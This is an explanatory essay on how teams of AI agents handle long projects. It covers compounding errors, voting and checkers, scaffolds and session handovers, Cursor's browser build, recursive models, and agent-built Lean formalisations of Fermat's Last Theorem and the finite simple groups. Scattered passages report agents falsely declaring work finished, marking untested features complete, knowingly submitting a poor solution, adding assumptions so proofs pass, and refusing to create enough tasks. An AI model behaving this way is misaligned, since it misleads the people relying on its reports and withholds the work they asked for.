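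Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories that contained errors. The largest models the researchers tested, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 if all their earlier answers were correct, but still got worse if the researchers planted errors. Asking models to recheck their work on every turn had mixed results, because the checking filled up the context window and the models made mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote on each turn barely helped. This need not contradict MAKER, whose agents wrote out their reasoning before each move and started from a position that a vote had already settled.

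Two changes did work. Dropping older turns from the context window reduced the problem. This was possible because the next turn needs only the latest total from the history. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every answer in their history was wrong.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Given all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% reliability, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. Both are 2025 models, and current ones are much stronger. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 additions and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 2,000, so both would have scored nearly full marks on a test of single additions.

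Later work suggests that reasoning doesn't always stop earlier errors from leading to new ones. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models reasoning tasks with failed attempts already in the context. Performance dropped by 10 to 20%, and the new attempts tended to contain errors similar to the old ones. Neither outside feedback nor successful self-verification removed the effect. The results may differ from Sinha's because the tasks differ. Sinha's reasoning models didn't look back at their earlier answers when they added the next number, but a model trying to improve a failed solution has to read it.

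The effect is harder to measure in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed agent runs on three benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures looked like self-conditioning, but they admit that such judgments are subjective. Difficult tasks also cause both more errors and more failures, so the two would be correlated even if seeing an error did no harm. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) controlled for this by restarting agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, from the same situation and with the same number of actions left, so that the runs differed only in their recorded history. The record of past errors made agents less successful. The paper therefore proposes training agents to avoid needless failed actions as well as to reach the right result.

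Some records of mistakes may still be useful. *When to Intervene?* found that agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of errors of other types. The agents may have learned from the first repair, or some types of error may just be easy to repair. If they did learn from it, a good handover should record what went wrong and what fixed it, but not every failed attempt.

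Starting each step in a fresh session, as MAKER does, prevents an agent from imitating old mistakes but doesn't remove their results. If one session passes on a wrong total, the next can't detect the error unless it can recalculate the total from the beginning. Each fresh session also needs a complete written record of the current state of the work, which takes three short lists in the Towers of Hanoi and much more in a software project.

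### When every attempt goes wrong in the same way

The formulas for checking and voting both assume that each new attempt has a new chance of success. Suppose instead that agents misread certain steps, 1 in 1,000 on average, on every attempt and do all the others perfectly. A chain of 1,000 steps then succeeds only 37% of the time, which is the chance that it contains none of the steps they misread. Repeating each step, however many times, doesn't improve the odds.

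A checker gives some warning when agents misread a step, whereas a unanimous vote looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong. If the checker catches 95% of wrong results, agents working on a misread step will make about 20 attempts on average before a wrong answer gets through. Five rejections in a row would almost never happen on a normal step, so the software can stop there and call for help.

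MAKER nearly failed this way. The vote on step 10,241 took 18 rounds, far more than any other. Each list showed a peg's disks from bottom to top, but some agents took the first disk in one list to be the top one, so they tried to put disk 13 on disk 14, which was under ten other disks. Luckily, they disagreed about where disk 13 would end up. Each vote covered the resulting position as well as the move, so the wrong votes were split between two candidates, and the right answer eventually pulled ahead.

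Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested 10,000 random steps twice and found none that went wrong both times. That result is still compatible with repeated errors on up to about 0.03% of steps, or about 300 moves in the full puzzle. The perfect run is much stronger evidence that no such moves existed, but only for this puzzle and this model. The full run also produced more steps with two wrong answers in the first two rounds than independent errors would explain, until the filter removed some of them.

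On harder questions, repeated errors are common. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured how strongly repeated answers from the same model are correlated, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, and found values from 0.53 to 0.97. With correlation ρ, N votes carry as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. This can never exceed 1/ρ, so even at 0.53 an unlimited number of votes is worth fewer than two independent ones. Voting can still help a lot when the wrong answers differ from each other. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points to an earlier result in which it raised a model's score on school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points. But as the number of votes grows, the score approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right, and then stops improving.

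Using different models is of limited help because their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often chose the same wrong answer, and that the more accurate ones agreed more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 had the right answer.

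A vote can't produce the right answer if no model gives it. If all the models fail on the same share β of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition maths problems and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2%. That figure rests on only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared mistake. But even a rate close to that would be too high for a chain, because if 5% of steps were beyond every available model, only about 60% of ten-step chains would avoid them all.

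*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates how much error remains after unlimited votes in a standard statistical model, where each voter's chance of a mistake depends partly on a factor that all the voters share:

$$e_{\infty} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal bell curve, and ρ measures how much the shared factor matters. With p = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5, the remaining error rate is about 0.05% per step, so a 1,000-step chain succeeds about 61% of the time. Unlimited voting with moderately correlated errors therefore does about as well as a checker that catches 95% of independent errors. The true success rate may be lower, because Chen found that real models all fail together about 2.5 times as often as a similar calculation predicts.

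Checkers that are language models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding a second and third reviewer to each step may therefore raise a project's cost far more than its reliability.

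An agent is more likely to fail repeatedly at a large step than at a single move in a puzzle. If an agent can't do a third of the steps, as with GPT-5 on METR's tasks of around two hours, a chain of ten will include at least one impossible step 98% of the time. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In 56 others, the error came from a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

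Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the instructions between attempts, so that one misleading phrasing doesn't affect every vote. This could have helped on step 10,241, where the agents could do the move but misread the list. If the models share a misconception, rewording can't help, and the correction has to come from something that doesn't rely on their judgment, such as a test suite, a proof assistant or a person who knows better.

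## How does a scaffold carry a project from one session to the next?

When a new session takes over a half-built application, its context window contains no record of which features are missing, which bugs are known or why past decisions were made. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to software engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. "Harness" is another word for a scaffold.

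### One application, many sessions

Anthropic's example is a request to build a copy of claude.ai, its chatbot website. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in two ways when given only that request and a series of context windows. It tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half written and no notes, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the application to run again. Later in the project, it would find that many features already worked and declare the job finished.

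Anthropic's solution was to have the first session prepare the project instead of building it. That session expands the request into a list of more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it and a pass/fail field initially set to fail. It also writes a script to launch the application, starts a progress log, and sets up git, a version-control program that keeps every saved version of the code.

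*How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) describes the routine that all later sessions follow. Suppose the agent in session 40 reads in the log that session 39 finished the message box. It launches the application and sends a test message, in case session 39 left something broken. It then picks one failing feature from the list, say the New Chat button, and writes the code. To test it, the agent clicks the button in a real browser and checks that a new conversation appears in the sidebar. Finally, it saves the code in git, changes the feature's field from false to true and adds a few lines to the log. The agent in session 41 starts with an empty context window and can learn about session 40 only from those three records.

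The records prevent both original failures. A session limited to one feature rarely runs out of context, and an agent can't easily conclude that the project is finished while the list shows 60 failing features. But a feature's mark is only as reliable as the test used to check it. According to *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, agents often marked features as complete without trying them as a user would, and their browser tool couldn't detect some pop-up alerts.

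The list also divides the project into parts, and one session writes it before any code exists. Prabaker and Wilson acknowledge that this could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. The routine solves the handover but assumes that somebody can make a good plan before the work starts. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, says that you can build a working version of the scaffold in an evening with a short script and one structured file.

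### What gets lost

Scaffolds keep state in several ways, often at the same time, and each of them loses something different.

| Way of keeping state | What the next session gets | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a full context window | A short account of the work so far | Exact numbers and error messages, and anything that looked unimportant at the time |
| Progress file | Whatever earlier sessions wrote down | Whatever they didn't think to write down, such as an approach they rejected |
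| Version control | Every saved version of the code, with a short message for each | The reasons behind changes, and experiments that the agent deleted before saving |
| Shared task list | What is finished and what remains | How one task affects another, and any work that isn't on the list |
| Sub-agent with its own window | The sub-agent's answer or report | The evidence it read, and any doubts it left out |
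| Dependency graph | Which tasks must wait for others | Dependencies that nobody foresaw |

Summarising, which engineers call compaction, lets the same session continue. But a long project needs many summaries, and each one summarises the last. If each summary keeps a particular detail 95% of the time, the detail has only a 36% chance of surviving 20 of them. A log that agents only add to doesn't lose details this way, but it keeps growing, like the notes in Ought's relay.

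Compaction also failed to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up work too early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), Anthropic reports that summaries weren't enough because the agent never got a clean start. Starting a new session solved the problem, but the handover then had to contain everything the next agent needed.

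A scaffold can also keep the complete record in storage and shorten only what the model sees. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced old test logs and file contents with short stubs and gave the models a tool for retrieving the originals. The models rarely used the tool, and it didn't improve their accuracy. Perhaps they seldom needed the missing text, or perhaps they couldn't tell that they needed it. Ought's judges had similar trouble noticing missing evidence.

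Information also has to get back to whoever planned the work. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Meta to translate a mathematics textbook into Lean, a proof assistant. In early experiments, one agent wrote all the theorem statements in a paper and supervised a separate agent for each proof. This worked for simple papers and single chapters but couldn't scale further, because the scaffold handled context poorly.

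The full project used git, and each agent worked on its own branch, a private copy of the code that it could later merge into the shared version. Agents could also leave short text files describing problems, so an agent that couldn't prove a theorem could report that the statement was wrong, and a different agent could fix it. Reviewer agents checked each change before it joined a queue for merging. The queue became a bottleneck. By the time a change reached the front, the shared version had sometimes changed so much that the agent had to revise its work and queue again.

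### How Cursor built a browser

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, tried a series of designs for getting agents to build a web browser from scratch. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) outlines these designs, and *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin, 2026) explains what went wrong with each.

Lin first asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan and kept telling it to continue. The model wrote good code in small pieces, but lost track of the project and repeatedly announced success when it was far from done. Next, an agent made a dependency graph, and Lin started other agents on the tasks that could run in parallel. They did more work, but the results were hardly better, because the agents couldn't communicate or comment on the project as a whole.

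Cursor then tried a team of equal agents that chose their own tasks and recorded them in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents got about as much done as one to three would have. Cursor replaced the lock with a rule that rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent read it, which reduced the waiting. But agents still tended to make small, safe edits, and none took on the difficult parts.

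Giving agents separate roles helped. A planner wrote the plan, an executor assigned its tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. But this setup was too rigid, since each round had to wait for the slowest worker and the plan couldn't change when workers discovered something new. Cursor therefore merged the planner into the executor and dropped the judge. The executor now had to plan, explore, assign work, review code, merge it and decide when to stop. With so many roles, it sometimes went idle, refused to create more than a few tasks, did the work itself or declared the project complete too early.

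The design that lasted is a tree of planners and workers. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. When part of the work is big enough, it creates a subplanner for that part, which can create subplanners of its own. Each worker gets one task and its own copy of the code, but no information about the larger system. When it finishes, it sends its planner a single report covering what it did and any concerns, unexpected findings or departures from the task. The planner reads the report, looks at the latest code and decides what to do next.

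This is close to Cotra's scheme of manager agents and workers. The main improvement over the dependency graph is that the planners revise how the work is split as reports come in, so they don't have to get it right at the start.

Cursor also gave up on checking everything. At first, every saved change had to be completely correct, and a single typo could bring the whole system to a halt as many agents rushed to fix the same mistake. When Cursor allowed some errors, agents fixed them soon afterwards, and the number of errors stayed small and steady. The chain formula assumes that one uncorrected error ruins the project, but code under construction can tolerate errors as long as agents repair them fast enough. If agents introduce a errors an hour and fix a share f of the open ones each hour, the number of open errors settles at

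$$E = \frac{a}{f}$$

If 50 new errors appear each hour and a fifth of the open ones are fixed, the number of open errors would settle at 250. Because the number never reaches zero, Lin recommends a separate clean-up before release. The formula covers only the errors that agents can find.

The agents ran for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Lin says that the system needed no intervention once it started, and that the result was almost entirely runnable. This is good evidence that workers who see only their own task can keep extending a very large program, but weaker evidence that they can build a good one. Cursor did not intend the browser for outside use and expected its code to have flaws. Some of the code leaked memory or locked up. Gloeckle and colleagues mention accusations that the browser relied heavily on existing open-source projects, and Lin concedes that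 the agents used some outside components they could have written themselves.

People also did some of the planning between runs. An early version had settled on a structure that couldn't grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original instructions. People gave a later run explicit rules about outside components. Small changes in the wording of instructions had large effects. Planners produced only a few tasks when asked for "many tasks", but planned much more ambitious work when asked for 20 to 100.

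### Models that call themselves

Cursor's planners delegate work by writing a description of each task. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), a model can delegate by writing a program, which makes it practical to create thousands of subtasks at once.

Their scaffold stores the full input outside the main model's window, as a variable in a programming environment, and tells the model only how long the text is and how it begins. The model then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and call another model on each piece. The answers go into further variables, so they don't fill up the main window either. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains, each call works on its subproblem in its own context and returns only the answer. This looks a lot like Christiano's tree of Hughs, except that the model decides how to split the question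 after looking at the material.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on several benchmarks with GPT-5, using the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the smaller calls. CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about a collection of code. BrowseComp-Plus requires a model to piece together an answer from a thousand documents. In OOLONG, the answer depends on nearly every line of the input, and in OOLONG-Pairs, it depends on nearly every pair of lines.

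| | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Recursive, no further calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, three levels of calls | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

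In the last column, GPT-5 scored almost nothing even though its window could hold the inputs about eight times over, so lack of room can't have been the problem. Summaries didn't help because the task needs nearly all of the details. The recursive scaffold could go through the pairs in a loop. However, this test has only 20 questions, and the comparison with summaries is a little unfair because Zhang and colleagues used the smaller GPT-5-nano to write them to save money.

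On the two tests with the longest inputs, most of the gain came from moving the text out of the context window, and the extra calls added little. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 64 on CodeQA and 94 on BrowseComp-Plus when it could read the input from a file.

Another of their experiments, more relevant to long projects, used LongCoT-mini, a set of hard problems each made up of subproblems that depend on each other. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of the problems alone, 50.6% with the recursive scaffold, and 65.6% when the scaffold came with hints about how to split them. In mathematics, however, the scaffold without hints reduced the score from 26% to 5.6%, and adding the hints raised it to 32%. In computer science, the score fell from 40.4% to 11% and then rose to 46%. GPT-5.2 could evidently solve many of the subproblems, but in these two subjects it did worse when it had to split the problems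 itself than when it had no scaffold.

More levels of splitting can also make results worse. Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, often made programming mistakes when it wrote the calls, and each extra level gave it more chances to make them. On OOLONG its score fell from 48 with one level to 26 with two. Even where recursion works well, these tests are easier than a project because all the information is in the input from the start, whereas agents on a project keep changing what they are working on.

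### Does a better scaffold let the same model finish longer tasks?

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two popular commercial scaffolds with METR's own. It measured Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which can start sub-agents and encourages to-do lists, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. METR had earlier measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a plain loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again, and GPT-5 in Triframe, where several sub-agents propose each action and others rate the proposals.

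Neither product made a significant difference. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its preliminary result. A plan could even hinder the work. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

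METR points out that these products mostly serve people who check in on the work, while its tests leave the agent alone. METR also chooses tasks that don't divide trivially into independent pieces, which makes any benefit from splitting them harder to detect. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite, so the comparison provides little evidence about projects that take weeks.

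The benefit is easier to see when the context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested two scaffolds on 169 software repairs, using a Qwen model with a window of 20,480 tokens. The basic scaffold kept the whole conversation and stopped when the window was full. The improved one shortened older results, in one case from 26,684 characters to 512, and prompted the model to change its approach when it kept repeating itself. With the improved scaffold, the model completed 72 repairs instead of 43. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the two scaffolds did about equally well.

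Lewis changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect came from the shortening. Fan and colleagues varied the parts of a scaffold separately and also found that managing the context helped most when the window was small. They attribute most of the benefit to runs that would otherwise have ended because the window was full. Managing the context let these runs continue but didn't much change how the agents worked.

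Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, suggested in 2026, as a rule of thumb, that scaffolding becomes quite important once a task would naturally fill at least about a third of the context window. This is a judgement from experience, but it fits Lewis's results. A third of the small window is less than 7,000 tokens, which a few source files would use up, while a third of the large one is about 87,000. Greenblatt also thought that better scaffolds might make a moderately big difference on METR's tasks, but he attributed most of the gap between METR's horizons and the much longer projects that agents completed elsewhere to differences in the kind of task.

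When the context window isn't the limit, the choice of scaffold has smaller and less predictable effects. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 80 tasks in Anthropic's own scaffold and in a general-purpose one. In Anthropic's scaffold, the model scored 9 percentage points lower on the 61 tasks that involved existing code and 23.7 points higher on the 19 programming-contest problems, so the overall scores were nearly equal. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models in three scaffolds each on 36 long tasks in AI research and development. The scaffold hardly affected the best of three attempts but somewhat affected the average, so a scaffold that adds little to what a model can do may still make it more dependable. This is useful in a chain because each step starts from what the last one produced.

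Scaffolds also affect how agents fail. Vats and Golev (*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, 2026) ran two models in three scaffolds and found that each scaffold had its own typical failures, whichever model it used. Agents tended to reason badly in one scaffold, to fail at checking their work or run out of turns in another, and to idle until time ran out in the third.

In a single comparison, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to make a program for designing retro video games, once alone and once in a scaffold with a planner, a builder and an evaluator. The solo version looked finished, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The scaffold's version produced a playable game. Before each stage, the builder and evaluator agreed on what would count as done, with 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The evaluator then tested the running program. The experiment shows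 the value of a checker that tries to play the game, but it can't show how well a single agent would have done with the same budget, because the scaffold cost over 20 times as much.

### What newer models can do without

Much of this scaffolding compensates for weaknesses that later models don't have. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't rush to finish as its context window filled up, so Anthropic no longer had to keep starting fresh sessions. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the build into one-feature stages. The builder then worked coherently for more than two hours on a browser-based music-production program, with automatic summaries when its window filled up. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model can't do, which "can go stale as models improve".

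Fan and colleagues saw a similar change when they compared models of different strengths. Keeping a written plan helped weaker models solve more tasks. Stronger models solved about as many tasks with or without a plan, but keeping one saved money by cutting out unnecessary checks at the end.

The planner and evaluator remained useful. Without the planner, Opus 4.6 started building immediately and produced a less ambitious program. The evaluator found that several central features of the music program appeared on screen but didn't work. For example, a user couldn't drag clips along the timeline. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is near the limit of what the model can do alone, and that this limit rises with each new model.

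After Anthropic dropped the explicit stages, its agents still split the work. The builder chose the order and kept track of it in one continuous session. This works as long as the summaries preserve what matters, but Prabaker and Wilson warn that summaries lose details and drift. A larger context window delays the first summary, but a big enough project will still overflow it. At roughly ten tokens a line, the million lines of Cursor's browser would fill a million-token window ten times, not counting any record of how the agents wrote them. Hundreds of agents working at once would also need something to divide the work among them, however much each one can read.

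Longer sessions make splitting easier because catching up takes a smaller share of each one. If reading the handover takes the equivalent of an hour, it uses half of a two-hour shift but only a fortieth of a working week. Better models therefore let scaffolds split a project into fewer, larger pieces, which also leaves fewer boundaries for a planner to misplace.

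## Which months-long projects have teams of agents finished?

In 2026, agents finished several projects that would have taken people months or years. The largest were formalisations, which rewrite a mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step. A formal proof has to include everything that a proof for human readers would skip as obvious or cite from earlier papers.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

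Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, more than 350 years after Fermat claimed to have one. Ngo used this as an example of a project that takes people far longer than a year. The agents had the easier task of formalising a known proof, but mathematicians still expected that to take years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community effort to formalise the theorem since 2024, with a five-year grant of £1 million, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

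The first attempts with agents failed. Anthropic reports that its agents made some early progress but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, adds that the agents duplicated each other's work. Even so, about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate (repetitive code that software generates), came from these attempts. That is over 700,000 lines, so the agents could evidently do many of the steps before they could manage the project.

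The team then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, now a researcher at Anthropic, designed with collaborators at Columbia. It divides the work into cards, each holding one theorem statement and, once an agent has found it, a proof. An agent can prove a statement by assuming smaller ones, each of which becomes its own card. Lean, the proof assistant, checks that the larger statement follows from the smaller ones. The platform marks a card as proved once agents have proved every statement it depends on.

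The top of the tree for Fermat's Last Theorem looks roughly like this:

- Fermat's Last Theorem is true. *If it had a counterexample, mathematicians could use the numbers to build an unusual equation called a Frey curve.*
  - A certain algebraic structure attached to the Frey curve doesn't break into smaller parts. *This follows from work by Barry Mazur.*
  - The Frey curve is modular, meaning that it matches a highly symmetrical function called a modular form. *This is Wiles's part.*
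  - If both of these are true, there is a matching modular form of a particularly simple kind. *This follows from work by Kenneth Ribet.*
  - No modular form of that kind exists. *So there is no counterexample.*

An agent working on Ribet's part doesn't need to know how others will prove that the curve is modular, because it can rely on the exact statement in a way it couldn't rely on a progress file.

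The graph also helped agents choose what to do next, since any agent could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so many agents can work at once without editing the same file. It also describes each statement in ordinary language, which helps agents find results to reuse.

### Eleven days

The successful run lasted from the early hours of 7 August 2026 to 10 p.m. on 17 August. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. Dozens of agents wrote it, using about six billion output tokens from an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. That averages about 200,000 tokens and 440 lines per theorem, though one agent wrote a 7,300-line proof that Lean accepted on the first attempt.

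The project needed a very good checker because it had so many steps. If each of the 29,511 theorems had a 99.99% chance of being right and nobody checked them, the complete proof would have only a 5% chance of being right.

Lean rejects wrong proofs, but it doesn't detect that a statement is false. Agents could work on a false statement indefinitely, holding up everything above it in the tree. So before anyone tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that these checks caught several false statements early.

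The reviewers made mistakes as well. On the last morning, an agent approved a false lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a bigger one) because it had argued that a certain case would work out. Another agent calculated the case and found a counterexample. That evening, a reviewer realised that it had approved a different lemma by cancelling a multiplication where this isn't allowed. For example, 10° and 190° are different angles, but doubling them gives the same angle, because 380° is a full turn plus 20°. The reviewer found the mistake only because another agent had objected. Copies of a model tend to make the same errors, but a second copy can still help if it checks in a different way, such as by calculating instead of arguing.

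The agents were poor at estimating how long steps would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's part would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. They expected another step to take weeks, and it took two hours and 16 minutes. They also underestimated one lemma, labelling it a few days' work even though its proof depended on Ribet's result, which they had estimated would take months. A fixed schedule based on these estimates would have been useless, but the agents could revise the graph as they learned more.

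### What Lean guarantees

Lean uses a small program called the kernel to check that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel works properly and accepts the proof, the conclusion follows, even if the agent's reasoning was confused. Researchers have found bugs in Lean before, so the team also ran the proof through nanoda, an independently written version of the kernel, which accepted all of it.

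The kernel doesn't check whether a statement means what people think it means. If someone defines "prime" incorrectly, Lean will accept theorems about the wrong numbers. This is a small risk for Fermat's Last Theorem, because its statement takes one line and uses only elementary arithmetic. A separate tool confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the intended statement. Unusual definitions elsewhere in the 13 million lines can't weaken that result, so a reader who trusts the kernel needs to check very little.

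Prove2Me's own mark of "proved" guarantees less, because the platform checks each card only against the statements directly below it, which could in principle miss a circular argument. When a person on the team asked whether the theorem was now formalised, an agent explained that the independent recheck was still to come. The team recompiled all 29,511 cards the next morning and built the whole tree as a single project the day after. Buzzard also compiled the code himself and looked for tricks. He inspected about 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs, and judged it extremely unlikely that the agents had exploited a flaw in Lean.

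The proof is correct but badly organised. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude found that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Claude attributed the duplication to agents proving each card in isolation. When the team updated Lean and Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics, 5,672 proof files needed individual repairs. Mathlib wouldn't accept the proof in its present form, partly because people can't easily read or reuse it.

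### What people contributed to the Fermat proof

During the run, people wrote no mathematics or Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. For example, Peng told the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon.

But people had done a great deal before the run began. The proof follows Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's published account of Wiles's argument, and its opening follows the plan of Buzzard's project. The agents also adapted 106 files from that project and another, and built on Mathlib. Mathematicians had worked out the large parts of the tree decades earlier. The agents had to turn a few famous theorems into tens of thousands of statements small enough to prove, many about objects nobody had yet defined in Lean.

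Changes other than the new platform may have helped the successful attempt, since Anthropic's account doesn't describe a controlled comparison. The Next Web nevertheless treats the platform as the only difference between that attempt and the failed ones. A later experiment suggests that newer models don't need Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents running an early version of that model produced the proof again in 28.7 hours. They had ordinary programming tools and a shared database, where they claimed tasks and left notes. One agent led the others. No researcher steered them, though the scaffold sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of how much time remained.

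These agents used a third as many output tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. Much of the original must therefore have been avoidable. But they had a considerable head start, because Anthropic gave them a one-sentence sketch of the argument, a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones along the way), the definitions those statements used, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The experiment is good evidence that agents can divide up the work between milestones and put the results together, but much weaker evidence about whether they could have chosen the milestones.

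### The classification of finite simple groups

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, which don't break down any further, and the classification lists every finite simple group. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

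People planned much more of this project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the initial blueprint that Axiom gave its agents, with 108 milestones drawing on 139 papers and books. According to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report from 虎嗅网, Axiom's staff divided the proof into these milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Agents then claimed tasks, and lead agents split the difficult arguments further. An agent that needed a result nobody had proved yet could hand it to another agent. The finished version lists 715 papers and books, so the initial blueprint covered only part of what the project would need.

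Another Chinese report, 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), says that early on, agents kept adding assumptions to the theorems they were supposed to prove. This was like being asked to show that a bridge can carry heavy lorries, and showing only that it can if its piers are strong enough. Lean accepted the proofs because they were valid, but they didn't establish what the project needed, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on them. Prove2Me offers some protection against this, because a proof has to match the exact statement on its card.

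The project almost stalled on 13 October. Dozens of agents were still writing code, but they completed only one of the project's larger proof tasks that day. The remaining tasks contained many smaller unsolved problems, so it was hard to tell how much progress each new piece of code made. Axiom split these tasks into smaller, more explicit ones and required the agents to explain how the pieces would combine into the result. In this case, the agents could write proofs faster than they could organise them, and people had to step in to divide up the work.

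The blueprint also contained a mistake that careful work could not overcome. While translating the literature, the agents found 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments, as well as many small errors. The most serious problem was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to work out the structure of a whole group from part of it. The proof assumed that a certain operation on groups from a particular family always produces simple groups from the same family. This is like assuming that half of an even number is always even, which is false for 6. The agents found a group for which the proof's assumption is false.

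*The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) notes that the theorem itself is true, but that the project needed a different proof. Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, and a theory that Solomon had developed in 1976 suggested a way around the gap. The agents then formulated and proved a new result that made this route work, though Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route that doesn't need it. The agents had noticed by themselves that the plan was wrong, but they repaired it with the experts' help.

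Another project had been working towards the same classification with less human planning. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system, developed mainly at Tsinghua University, that starts from the original papers and works out for itself which results depend on which. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the system formalised four important theorems in about 994,000 lines of code between January and August 2026. The longest chain of dependencies had 458 levels. One of the four, the Feit–Thompson theorem, had previously taken 15 people six years to formalise.

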